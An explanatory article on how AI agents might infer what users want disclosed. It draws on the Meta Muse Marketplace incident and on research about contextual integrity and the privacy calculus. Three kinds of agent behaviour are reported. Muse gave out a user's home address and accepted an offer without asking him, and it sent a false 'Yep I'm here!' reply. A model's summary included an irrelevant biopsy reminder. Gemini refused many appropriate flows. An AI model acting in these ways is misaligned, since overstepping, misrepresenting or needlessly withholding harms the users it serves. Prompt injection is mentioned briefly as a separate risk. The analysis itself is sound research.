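# How an AI agent can infer what a user would want disclosed when no rule covers the case

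## The decision an agent faces when no rule applies

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person. They answer email, book appointments, and buy and sell things, often while the person is busy elsewhere. Most of these tasks involve disclosing information about the user. For example, a courier needs an address, and a restaurant may need to know about an allergy. Users settle some of these disclosures in advance through instructions and settings, but they can't list every fact an agent might have reason to mention or everyone it might tell. When no instruction or setting applies, the agent has to infer the user's *disclosure preference*, meaning what this user would want revealed, to whom, in what detail and for what purpose.

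The Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes one such inference going wrong. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, wanted to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he handed the sale to Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer his home address. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes the times of the attempted pickup from a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m., received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account at 9:27, gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating.

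In one sense, a rule did cover this disclosure. Robb had clicked "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, and he had put his pickup address into a template for replies to prospective buyers. He later learned that the disclosure resulted from those permissions. But he had assumed that Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer. The permission gave Muse access to the address, but Robb had never considered whether Muse should give it to this buyer, that evening, before he knew that anyone was coming. An *unfamiliar situation* is a disclosure decision like this one, which no instruction, label or earlier decision of the user directly covers.

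Meta and Robb disagree about how far the agent strayed. David Singleton of the Muse team said that in similar past reports, Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and asking permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. To fix the problem, he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. That rule does not help with a buyer who asks for Robb's phone number or wants to know why he can't meet on Tuesday.

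Robb complained about *unwanted disclosure*, in which an agent reveals something the user would have withheld. The harm can be much worse than a bad rating. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned in a statement carried by Fast Company Middle East that agents working with minimal input from users could damage reputations or leak sensitive medical information. Such harm is also hard to repair. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, and the same is true of a home address that a stranger has learned.

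The opposite error is *unwanted withholding*, keeping back what the user would have revealed. If Muse had refused to give anyone the address, it could not have sold the keyboard to a buyer who wanted to collect it from Robb's door. Sataua (2026) points out in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that agents perform better the more they know about their users, and some of that benefit depends on passing the knowledge on. Withholding tends to go unnoticed. The buyer goes elsewhere or the restaurant serves the wrong dish, and no journalist reports it. A developer who counted only leaks would therefore be tempted to build an agent that shares nothing, which would not be very useful.

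### A meeting, a client and a clinic

Suppose a user has a meeting with a client on Thursday at ten, and she has just accepted an appointment at her fertility clinic for the same hour. Her agent can read her calendar and send email from her account, and she has asked it to resolve scheduling conflicts by itself. It now has to write to the client and propose another time. She has never told it what clients may know about her health, so it must decide for itself what reason to give.

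A common starting point is *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of its context. On this view, no fact is private or public in itself. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emotional distress, which a person may acceptably confide to a close friend but would generally do better not to vent in a high-stakes work meeting. The theory evaluates each *information flow*, meaning a single act of sharing, and describes it by five features.

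| Feature | In the meeting example | A change that could alter the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | An appointment at a fertility clinic | An appointment with a dentist |
| Subject | The user | A colleague who is having the treatment |
| Sender | The agent, writing from the user's account | The clinic |
| Recipient | The client | The user's sister |
| Condition or purpose | To explain a change of time, with no promise of confidence | In confidence, to arrange medical leave |

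The last row is the easiest to forget. Nissenbaum calls it the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes from one party to the other. This was the feature missing in the Muse case. Robb had himself supplied the data type (his pickup address), the subject (himself), the sender (Muse) and the kind of recipient (prospective buyers). He also wanted to approve the sale first, but he had not written down this condition because he took it for granted.

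The question of whether fertility treatment is private has no general answer. The five features give the agent writing the email a question it can at least investigate, which is whether people would think it appropriate for an assistant to tell a business client about its employer's fertility treatment just to move a meeting. Most people probably would not.

### What people accept and what this user wants

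That answer is a *privacy norm*, meaning what people in a society or setting generally accept as appropriate sharing. This user may differ from most people. Perhaps the client went through the same treatment last year, and she and the client have talked about it often, so a vague excuse would seem cold. Or perhaps she never tells clients anything about her life outside work and would resent even the word "medical". In either case, her disclosure preference would differ from the norm.

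Guo and colleagues have evidence that people's preferences can differ from privacy norms. They wrote nine versions of a disclosure for each of 61 everyday scenarios in which sharing the information breaks a privacy norm, then asked 169 participants whether they would feel comfortable with each version. One participant imagined a friend using an AI agent to tell another friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. Although the norm was for the friend to say nothing, the participant accepted versions that described the experience in general terms and refused detailed ones.

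The study also compared sharing by a person with sharing by that person's AI agent. Participants agreed with one another less when an agent did the sharing. They were judging imagined messages, but if the result holds outside the survey, the average opinion is a weaker guide for an AI agent than for a human assistant.

Guo and colleagues review several reasons to be cautious about inferring a user's preference from her behaviour, even though behaviour is what the agent can observe. Researchers have described a "privacy paradox", in which people say they value their privacy but share personal data anyway, partly because they are unaware of the risk and partly because they see a benefit. The design of an interface can also push the same person towards one choice or another. In one earlier study that Guo and colleagues cite, people with a favourable attitude to AI overlooked harmful leaks in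 messages that an agent had drafted for them. So if the user once approved a draft that mentioned her clinic, her approval is some evidence of her preference, but the agent can't tell whether she wanted the recipient to know or was only skimming the draft.

*Endorsement* is the user's agreement with an inferred preference after she has seen what it implies, which requires more of her than a click. Suppose the agent concludes from a few approved drafts that she is happy to tell clients about medical appointments. It could show her that conclusion, the messages it would send as a result, and the names of the clients who would receive them. If she still agrees, the agent has much better grounds for acting on the conclusion than the drafts alone provided.

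In Robb's keyboard sale, the norm, his preference, his behaviour and what he later endorsed did not all match. People who sell second-hand goods from home commonly give their address to a buyer who is coming to collect, so the norm allowed the disclosure. Robb wanted to give his consent first, but he had clicked "always allow", which suggested that the agent didn't need to ask. Once he saw what the click meant in practice, he did not endorse it. He corrected the agent and later disconnected it from most of his apps.

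### How much the message gives away

So far the choice has looked like one between telling the client and not telling. In practice the agent has several truthful replies available:

- "She has a conflict on Thursday at ten. Would Friday at the same time suit you?"
- "She has a medical appointment on Thursday at ten. Would Friday at the same time suit you?"
- "She has an appointment at a fertility clinic on Thursday at ten. Would Friday at the same time suit you?"

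The replies differ in *granularity*, the amount of detail a disclosure contains. Guo and colleagues divide it into three levels (general, moderately detailed and very detailed), and the replies roughly follow these levels. Any of them is enough to get the meeting moved. "A conflict" reveals almost nothing, but a touchy client may suspect that someone more important wanted the slot. "A medical appointment" removes that suspicion but tells the client that the user is seeing a doctor. Naming the clinic doesn't strengthen the excuse, and it lets the client infer much more, including that the user may be on parental leave before the contract ends.

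A made-up excuse, such as a trip abroad, is a false statement, so it falls outside this scale. It also carries the separate risk that the client finds out. Muse's "Yep I'm here!" was a mistake of this kind, separate from the matter of the address.

*Identifiability* is how easily a disclosure can be traced to the person it concerns. Guo and colleagues again use three levels. At the lowest level, the message contains nothing that could lead back to the person. At the middle level, it contains clues that identify nobody by themselves but might when combined with other information. At the highest level, it contains a name, a role or another direct identifier. An email about the user's own meeting is at the highest level however it is worded, because the client knows whose meeting it is.

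That changes when more people are involved. If two colleagues were also due to attend, the agent could write that "one of the team" has a medical appointment. The client could narrow down who it was to three people, and to one if the other two turned up to something else that morning. A message saying that the user and her husband are going to the clinic raises a further problem because it identifies a second person, who has given the agent no instructions.

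Guo and colleagues argue that risk grows along both dimensions, and that people will often accept more of one in exchange for less of the other. Someone may describe a friend's emotional struggles at length if the friend stays anonymous. The same person may tell an employer exactly who needs lighter duties without saying why. An agent that understands this can look for a version of the message that serves its purpose and that the user could accept. An agent that can only share or refuse would have to make one of the two errors.

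### Why the agent cannot simply ask every time

The agent can *escalate* by showing the user the draft and letting her decide. This may well be right in the fertility clinic case, but it fails as a general policy because a day's correspondence contains dozens of small disclosures, and a user who had to rule on each of them might as well write the emails herself.

She would also stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The figure only suggests fatigue. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so careful users would approve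 nearly all of them too. The figure also comes from an announcement that a mode with fewer prompts had become the default, and approving a command is different from deciding what a client may know. Still, Meta's executives had the same worry when they designed Muse. They told Axios, for *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex.

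Meta's answer was to put a separate system, Sentinel, between the agent and the outside world. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. More sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised go ahead. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide what counts as sensitive, and the type of action isn't enough to decide that. A reply to a buyer is harmless if it contains a price but may not be if it contains a home address. To decide which questions are worth interrupting the user for, the agent has to estimate what she would want, how sure it is of that and how much a mistake would harm her. It also has to make these estimates early. Robb says that Muse's question reached him when the buyer was already at the building.

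All of this assumes an ordinary task and an honest recipient. The client wants to know whether the meeting can move and isn't trying to learn medical details. Attacks are a different problem. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that the agent will follow them when it reads the text. Meta lists the theft of private data among the possible results. Its proposed defence, the Agents Rule of Two, is a framework for designing agents so that a successful attack does less damage. A better guess at the user's preferences would not limit the damage in this way, because an agent under attack may leak a fact that it had already marked as secret.

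An agent ordinarily needs some understanding of why people disclose things. It describes the situation by its five features and makes a first guess from general norms, allowing for the user's culture. It then corrects that guess using her earlier sharing decisions, or *precedents*, and asks her a few well-chosen questions where the precedents don't cover the case. Next it decides whether to share, say less, ask or withhold. The message it sends has to match that decision, and agents often fail at this even when they reason well about privacy. Finally, somebody has to check that the user endorses the preferences the agent has inferred.

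## What research on the privacy calculus says about why people disclose

An agent needs some account of why people disclose things before it can guess what its user would want a client to know. The most widely used account is the *privacy calculus*, a model in which people disclose personal information when the benefits they expect outweigh the risks they see. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 studies that used the model, published between 2018 and early 2023.

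### The terms of the calculus

In 1977 Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe described a "calculus of behavior" for offline disclosures. Peng and colleagues explain that Laufer and Wolfe placed the costs mainly in the future. Someone who discloses a fact can't be sure how well she will control it later, or what new technology will let other people do with it. In 1999 Mary Culnan and Pamela Armstrong applied the idea to companies and their customers. They found that customers would disclose more in return for better service, and also when they trusted the company to handle their data fairly.

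Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, applied the model to online shopping. They surveyed 369 people and fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships among survey measures at once. Privacy concerns made people less willing to supply the information that an online purchase requires. Trust in the internet and personal interest in what it offered could together outweigh those concerns.

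One can write the calculus as a subtraction:

V = B − (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ)

B is the benefit a person expects from disclosing, and each harm she can think of has a perceived probability p and a severity s. She discloses if V is above zero. The probabilities are her own estimates and may be badly wrong.

Most researchers have measured only parts of this formula. Of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured perceived risk and 62 measured privacy concern, a general unease about what others might do with one's information. Someone may be uneasy about a likely small harm or an unlikely terrible one, and a concern score doesn't show which. The usual statistical analysis also treats benefits and risks as separate predictors, so it doesn't test the difference between them, which is the point of the model. Only 32 of the studies examined disclosure itself, while 71 measured whether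 people intended or were willing to disclose.

Beke, Eggers and colleagues (2022), in *Consumers' Privacy Calculus*, measured more of the formula. They listed 34 possible consequences of letting a company collect personal data, covering the quality of the service, time, money, feelings, social life and security. Respondents rate how good or bad each consequence would be, from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive), and how likely it is, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Multiplying the two ratings and adding up the products gives a total score. The total includes benefits as well as harms, and both count for less when they are less likely.

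The method was designed for companies, but it also fits the email about the fertility clinic. Suppose the user rated three consequences of giving the client a reason (the ratings are invented):

| Consequence | How good or bad | Likelihood if the email names the clinic | Likelihood if it mentions only a medical appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client moves the meeting without taking offence | +2 | 6 | 6 |
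| The client guesses that she may take parental leave and hires someone else | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| She feels exposed at their next meeting | −2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total score | | −7 | +5 |

Both versions of the email have the same benefit, but the vaguer one scores better in the privacy calculus because giving less detail makes the harms less likely.

The totals are useful for comparing options, but they are not expected values. A "very likely" consequence counts only seven times as much as a "very unlikely" one, and the worst harm counts only three times as much as a mild annoyance. The scale therefore doesn't represent a remote chance of disaster very well.

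### How well the calculus predicts what people do

In a survey of 368 Dutch people, Beke and colleagues found that the score explained 36.7% of the variation in willingness to let a telecom or insurance company collect data, compared with 7.4% for privacy concern and 12.2% for trust. Scores were much lower when people considered the information sensitive, but how long they had been customers made no difference. If this carries over from companies to people, an agent shouldn't assume that the user would tell someone about her treatment just because that person has been a client for ten years.

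The researchers then looked at a real choice made by customers of a Dutch insurer, which was planning a car policy that required data about their driving. Among the customers who completed the survey, 616 had been willing to switch to the policy and 84 had refused. The average calculus score was 58 for the willing customers and −132 for those who refused. Models that used trust or privacy concern predicted that every customer would accept, whereas the calculus score could identify people who had refused.

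This is good evidence that benefits belong in the model, but weaker evidence that people weigh them against the risks before deciding. The customers rated the consequences after making their choice, and someone who has just turned down a policy has a reason to describe its risks as likely. A new insurance policy also has attractions and drawbacks unrelated to privacy.

There is also some doubt about subtracting harms from benefits, which makes a harm count the same however large the benefit is. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) discusses a German study of a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, in which privacy concerns did less to put people off using the app when they saw large benefits in it. An agent that adds up fixed penalties for each sensitive fact would miss this kind of interaction.

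### The privacy paradox

People who worry more about privacy share only slightly less than others. If people weigh risks when deciding what to share, the difference should be larger. This mismatch between worry and behaviour is called the privacy paradox, a term Susan Barnes popularised in 2006 in an article about young people on social networks.

*A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* (Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, 2021) reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on the gap between people's privacy concerns and what they share. Baruh and colleagues combined 37 studies and found a correlation of −0.13 between concern about online privacy and sharing information online. Yu and colleagues later found −0.06. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so concern accounts for less than 2% of the variation in sharing on the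 first estimate and less than 0.5% on the second. An agent that knew only that its user was "very concerned about privacy" would know little about what she tells her clients.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in his 2021 article *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* that there is no paradox. People who share a fact are deciding about risk in one context, while people who tell a survey that they value privacy are describing its worth across many contexts. A user can care a great deal about privacy and still tell one colleague about her treatment because she trusts that colleague. It doesn't follow that she places little value on privacy, or that she would tell the next colleague.

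Psychologists have a related explanation, the *principle of compatibility*. It holds that an attitude predicts an action well only when researchers measure both at the same level of detail. People's answers to a question about privacy in general should therefore be a poor guide to what they will disclose in a specific case.

Dienlin and colleagues could compare general and specific questions. They surveyed 1,403 people in Germany three times, at six-month intervals, in 2014 and 2015. Respondents said how concerned they were about privacy online. They also said how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online, such as their address or medical details, and how sensible they thought it was to disclose each kind.

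General privacy concern correlated with sharing at only −0.09, while thinking it sensible to disclose correlated with disclosing at 0.66. Part of this gap may come from the questionnaire, since people answered two matching lists about the same ten items and may have tried to be consistent. The sharing was also self-reported. But the gap is so large that specific attitudes are very probably the better guide to what people share.

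Those figures compare different people. An agent serves one person, so it also matters whether she shares less when she is more worried than usual. Dienlin and colleagues found a slight tendency to do so, with a correlation of −0.10. For the specific attitude, the correlation fell from 0.66 between people to 0.15 within the same person. Changes in concern or attitude had no detectable effect on sharing six months later. The survey can help explain why one user is more open than another, but it is much less useful for predicting when a particular user will change her mind.

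Some studies may have found no link because they measured one kind of cost or benefit and a different kind of disclosure. For example, a study might ask people whether they fear that companies will misuse their data and then count what they tell their friends. Peng and colleagues sorted costs and disclosures by whether they were informational, social, psychological or physical. They found mismatches in 16 of the 24 studies in which costs did not predict disclosure, compared with 25 of the 95 in which costs did. The explanation works less well for benefits, which often predicted disclosure even when the categories did not match.

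Wang and colleagues matched their measures of concern and behaviour from the start. They asked 1,398 American social media users separately about privacy from other people and privacy from institutions. People who worried more about other users did more to protect themselves from them, for example by limiting who could see a post, and the same held for institutions. The standardised effects were 0.22 and 0.24, which are modest but clearer than the correlations for general concern. These replies to the paradox overlap, however, because Tobias Dienlin is an author of both the German and the American study, and Peng and colleagues took their four categories from his work.

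In the fertility clinic email example, the agent can infer little about what the user would tell a client from her worries about how the clinic stores her records. It could infer much more from her view on whether clients should hear about her medical appointments.

### What people tell chatbots

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and also found a gap between concern and behaviour. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47.0% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% said they discussed their finances and 26.7% said they used it for mental health support.

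This is less contradictory than it sounds, partly because "health and wellness" could mean a diagnosis or a question about running shoes. Asking about a symptom also brings an immediate answer, while any harm from a leak is distant and uncertain, so the privacy calculus would often predict that people ask.

Tran and colleagues also asked the same people whether they would give chatbots access to more of their data, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Willingness to give access to email in return for more personalised answers averaged 16.6, and offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised this only to 24.7. Participants were willing to share only their chatbot history, which averaged 62.9 for personalised answers. Confiding in a chatbot therefore doesn't show that a user would let an agent read her email, let alone share its contents.

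Tran and colleagues also ran a *vignette study*, a survey in which people judge short scenarios that researchers vary systematically. Each participant judged 30 scenarios in which an organisation or a university researcher received their ChatGPT conversations. Participants found the sharing less appropriate when nobody had told them about it, when the conversations were not anonymous and when personal details were left in. Even these effects were small. Collecting the data without telling people, rather than asking them first, lowered the rating by about four points out of 100. People with stronger privacy concerns did not react more strongly to a lack of consent, which again suggests that general concern predicts little.

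The recipient, the purpose and the topic of the conversations had no detectable effect. This result fits poorly with contextual integrity, which includes all three among its five features. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may have objected to the sharing regardless of who received the data. The recipients were also all institutions or professional researchers, such as a hospital, an insurer or a university computer scientist. None was a friend, a sister or a client, so the result gives an agent no reason to ignore who will read its email.

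### When the same choice gives different answers

Even a specific choice may depend on how it is presented. In their 2013 article *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein described an experiment with gift cards in a shopping mall. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to her purchases. Every shopper faced the same choice of whether to give up $2 for anonymity.

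Among shoppers who received the anonymous card first and could swap it for the $12 one, 52.1% kept it. Among those who received the $12 card first, only 9.7% swapped it for the anonymous one. When shoppers chose between the two cards instead, 42.2% picked the anonymous one if the researchers mentioned it first, and 26.7% if they mentioned it second.

An agent that observed only the shoppers who started with the $12 card would conclude that one person in ten thinks anonymity is worth $2. If it observed only those who started with the anonymous card, it would conclude that about half do. The researchers had assigned the cards at random, so the two groups should have had much the same preferences and differed only in which card they already owned.

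Privacy settings work in a similar way, because most have a default that stays in place unless the user changes it. In a 2015 review in *Science*, Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and Loewenstein noted that defaults are convenient to keep and that people may take them as recommendations. More broadly, they concluded that people are often uncertain about the consequences of disclosure and about their own preferences, that their concern depends heavily on context, and that others, including companies that profit from the data, can influence how much they reveal.

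People do still have preferences about privacy. In the gift card experiment, some shoppers paid for anonymity even when everything else favoured the other card, so they presumably cared about it. But a user who accepts a default gives the agent weaker evidence of her preferences than one who goes out of her way to change it. Matt Robb's "always allow" is also weaker evidence, because it was an easy choice he made while connecting an app.

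### Private information with several owners

Sandra Petronio's *communication privacy management theory* starts from relationships, whereas the privacy calculus deals with one person weighing her own gains and losses. In her 2002 book *Boundaries of Privacy*, Petronio argues that people regard private information as something they own and draw boundaries around it. They decide who may cross a boundary by applying rules, many of which they learned long before the present case. When someone shares a fact, the listener becomes a co-owner, and the two need to agree on who else may know. Petronio uses the term *boundary turbulence* for what happens when they have never discussed it or one of them breaks the agreement.

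The two theories overlap, since Petronio counts weighing risks and benefits as one influence on people's rules. They differ most when a fact concerns more than one person. In the clinic example, the user's husband is a patient's partner and perhaps a patient himself, but a calculation of what she would gain or lose by telling the client leaves him out. On Petronio's theory, the agent would need to know what the couple had agreed to tell people, because her willingness alone would not be enough.

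Peng and colleagues found that none of the 119 studies applied the privacy calculus to revealing information about somebody else. They recommend adding factors such as whether the person realises that others share ownership of the information and whether she seeks their approval first. Petronio's theory also has a practical weakness. An agent following it would look for a couple's rules, but couples rarely write such rules down, and they may discover that they disagree only after one of them has told someone.

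### A proposal to build the calculus into an agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, propose combining the privacy calculus with contextual integrity. Their example is a conversational agent that could make better recommendations by using personal data, such as a long history of earlier chats. They use contextual integrity to describe the situation, C, by the five features of an information flow. They use the calculus to define a function, R(C, a), for how much the user would value the agent taking action a in that situation. A positive value means that, for her, the benefit outweighs the privacy risk.

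The agent can't observe R. It starts with a range of guesses about it and assigns each one a probability. Before acting in a new kind of situation, it explains the trade-off to the user, who may accept, refuse or react in some less direct way, such as rewording her request to reveal less. The agent then revises its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(R | H, f) ∝ P(f | R, C) × P(R | H)

H is the history of their interactions and f is the new feedback. A guess about the user becomes more probable if her latest reaction was more likely under that guess than under the others. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected value.

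Zhang and colleagues call their article a position paper, and it offers a framework and a list of open challenges rather than experimental results. Still, their formula helps to locate a problem. The term P(f | R, C) is the agent's theory of how a user with given preferences would react in a given situation. The gift card experiment suggests that the user's reaction also depends on the default and the order of the options, neither of which is among the five features in C. If the agent leaves them out, it will mistake the effect of a screen layout for a preference, and each further click will make it more confident in that mistake.

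One source of evidence that Zhang and colleagues suggest is the permissions a user has already granted to other apps on her phone, which an agent could treat as a first indication of her preferences. Those permissions may reflect what she wants, but they may equally reflect the choices that each app's designers made easiest.

### What an agent can use

For the email to the client, the agent can use the privacy calculus to ask better questions than "is this private?" It can ask what the user gains if the client knows the reason, what the client could do with the information, how likely that is, and how much it would hurt the user. It should also consider how sensitive the fact is, whether the message identifies the user, and whether anyone else has a claim to the information. If it knows the user's views on this kind of disclosure, it should give them more weight than her views on privacy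 in general. It should weigh its own possible mistakes in a separate calculation.

The agent should be much more careful about relying on the user's past behaviour. Beke and colleagues warn that people's actions may not reflect their own privacy calculus when they act out of habit, don't realise that anyone is collecting data or have no real alternative. The lack of an alternative may explain one result from their survey of 502 Americans about five technology companies. Respondents rated the consequences of sharing data with Google relatively poorly but were about as willing to share with it as with Apple. The researchers attribute this to many people seeing no other option for searching the web.

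The user's own history will contain similar cases. Suppose she once told a client about the clinic because he phoned while she was in the waiting room and heard a nurse call her name. She had little choice by then and may have regretted it since, but in her sent mail and call notes it might look like a decision to confide in clients.

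## Describing the situation and making a first guess from general norms

Before the agent can tell whether something in the user's history bears on the current request, it has to describe both in the same terms. It also needs a fallback for when the history contains nothing relevant, which for a new user is nearly always. The usual fallback is the privacy norm for that kind of situation. To find that norm, the agent can describe the request as an information flow, mark how sure it is of each feature of the flow, ask whether the task needs the information at all, and list the versions of the message it could send.

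### Writing down the flow

An agent that judges a whole email at once can easily miss an item that shouldn't be shared. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes an agent that must answer an email and has access to a résumé and a Social Security number. With only a general instruction to protect privacy, the agent sends the number. Microsoft's tool, PrivacyChecker, first extracts the five features of each flow and then judges the flows one at a time, allowing the résumé and blocking the number.

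For the email to the client, the agent's notes might look like this:

| Feature | What the agent has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | A calendar entry with the name of a fertility clinic | Known |
| Subject | The user, and perhaps her husband | Guessed |
| Sender | The agent, writing from the user's account | Known |
| Recipient | The client, and perhaps an assistant who reads the client's email | Guessed |
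| Purpose | To move Thursday's meeting | Known |
| Condition | Whether the client would keep the reason confidential, and whether the user would agree to give it | Missing |

The agent should mark a feature as known only if it can point to its source. Otherwise it will treat guesses as facts, and a guess about the recipient can easily be wrong.

One task can also contain several flows. *Contextual Integrity in Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes a patient who asks a medical chatbot whether to mention a diabetes diagnosis in an employer's wellness survey. Telling the chatbot is one flow. If the chatbot then drafts an answer that names the diagnosis and forwards it to the employer, that is a second flow, and the patient has not agreed to it. Likewise, when the agent reads the user's calendar and then emails the client, those are two separate flows.

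### Asking whether the task needs the fact

Many privacy laws require *data minimisation*, which means collecting, using and sharing only the personal information needed for a purpose. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, applies this principle by checking whether a message would still accomplish what the user asked for without a given item. If it would, the agent should leave the item out, even if it is harmless. *Minim* (2026) applies a similar rule with a filter that automatically scores each item an agent could see for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. The filter kept about 12% of the items and cut leakage by 89.9% compared with an unfiltered view.

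The test depends on knowing what the task is. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of data minimisation, because people describe tasks in ordinary language and rarely say which data the task requires. In an example from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to summarise a to-do list as a quick update for a brunch description, with a name and a time. The model copied in most of the list, including a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. Read literally, "summarise my list" covers the biopsy, but it is irrelevant to a brunch description.

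A recipient can also try to expand the task beyond what the user requested. In a simulated exchange in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), a consultant helping a farmer plan an irrigation system asked for the farmer's personal tax number to set up some software. The farmer questioned why the software needed it and offered a business identifier instead. In another version, the consultant brought up an application for a farming grant and presented the tax number as necessary for it. The farmer then reasoned that sharing the number immediately would help the application, although nobody had asked him to apply for a grant. An agent should therefore take the purpose of the task from its user's request. If the client writes back to ask whether everything is all right, the agent's task is still to move the meeting.

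The farmer's business identifier shows why the last step, listing the available versions, belongs here. The agent has at least two options besides its three replies to the client (a conflict, a medical appointment, an appointment at a fertility clinic). It could write "a personal appointment", or propose Friday without giving a reason.

The removal test seems too strict if applied literally. A client can move a meeting without knowing why, so the test would cut the reason and leave only the request. The user presumably also wants to keep the client's goodwill, and a short explanation may help with that. The email doesn't need the clinic's name, but whether it should include the word "medical" depends on how much this client minds being put off.

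### What missing context does to a judgement

An agent that skips the "missing" column will tend to fill the gap with an assumption. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether an insurance agent could send her clients' insurance information to a coworker in a Slack message. The model approved, although the correct label was "inappropriate". Its explanation was that such messages are generally secure if the company has standard security protocols, but the scenario didn't mention any protocols.

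The researchers tested three leading models of early 2025 on two sets of scenarios, in half of which sharing was appropriate. They measured unwanted disclosure by *precision*, the share of the information flows a model allowed that were appropriate, and unwanted withholding by *recall*, the share of the appropriate flows that it allowed. On the larger set, of 986 scenarios, Gemini's precision was 86.5% and its recall was 69.0%, so it refused almost a third of the appropriate flows. When the researchers added a sentence asking it to consider privacy norms, its recall fell to 40.6%, so its judgement depends too much on the wording of the question to be a reliable basis for sending an email.

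To find out how much of the trouble came from missing context, Yi and colleagues built Camber, a framework that uses a language model to write fuller versions of each scenario. It does so in three ways:

- It adds neutral detail to one of the features, for example that an alumnus had won recognition for his work in environmental science.
- It adds detail to one of the features that bears on the answer, for example that the alumnus's record carries a "do not disclose" mark.
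- It adds detail that settles an assumption of the kind models make. The researchers had read the models' explanations and sorted the assumptions into nine kinds, such as whether the subject had consented or whether the channel was suitable.

The table gives some of Gemini's results on the larger set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| What Camber added | Precision | Recall | F1 |
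|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5% | 69.0% | 76.8% |
| Neutral detail about the condition or purpose | 83.0% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Relevant detail about the condition or purpose | 99.8% | 88.8% | 94.0% |
| Whether the recipient had authorisation | 96.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Whether the information was sensitive | 97.4% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| Whether the subject had consented | 99.8% | 91.3% | 95.3% |

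Relevant facts helped a great deal, but extra words alone did not. The condition or purpose was the most ambiguous of the five features, and consent was the most useful single detail to clarify. People seem to have the same difficulty. When six of the researchers labelled a sample of scenarios, they agreed more often on the fuller versions.

These gains are larger than an agent should expect in practice. The language model that wrote the extra context had the correct answer and was instructed to make appropriate scenarios look more appropriate and inappropriate ones look less appropriate. In practice, the agent first has to find the facts, and they can suggest the wrong answer.

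Consent is especially difficult in the clinic example. In many of Camber's scenarios, the subject is a third party, and someone could look up whether that person consented. Here the subject is the user, and the agent is trying to infer whether she would consent. It can still look for the other missing facts, such as whether the client's address is a shared inbox or whether she and the client have written to each other about their health before.

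The model's own explanation is a poor guide to which missing details to fill in. Yi and colleagues found that clarifying an assumption the model had mentioned helped no more than clarifying one it hadn't. An agent would probably do better using the same checklist every time than asking itself what it is unsure about.

### How surveys measure norms

After describing the flow, the agent can consider what people generally think of similar flows. A language model has learned a good deal about this from its training data, but vignette studies measure it directly. Researchers write a sentence with a slot for each feature of the flow and fill the slots with every sensible combination of values. If two vignettes differ only in the recipient, any difference in their average ratings is due to the recipient or to chance.

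In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues used the method to study voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. They chose 15 types of data, including bank details, playlists and medical diagnoses. For flows to people, they combined each type with ten recipients, from the user's partner to visitors, and either stated a purpose or didn't, which made 300 flows (15 × 10 × 2). For flows to organisations, they combined each type with five recipients and seven sets of terms, such as keeping the data confidential or letting the user delete it, which made another 525.

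Each participant rated a random selection of the 825 flows from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). Abdi and colleagues analysed answers from 1,738 people. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues later reused the data in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) and reported 1,730 participants, with about 180 flows each.

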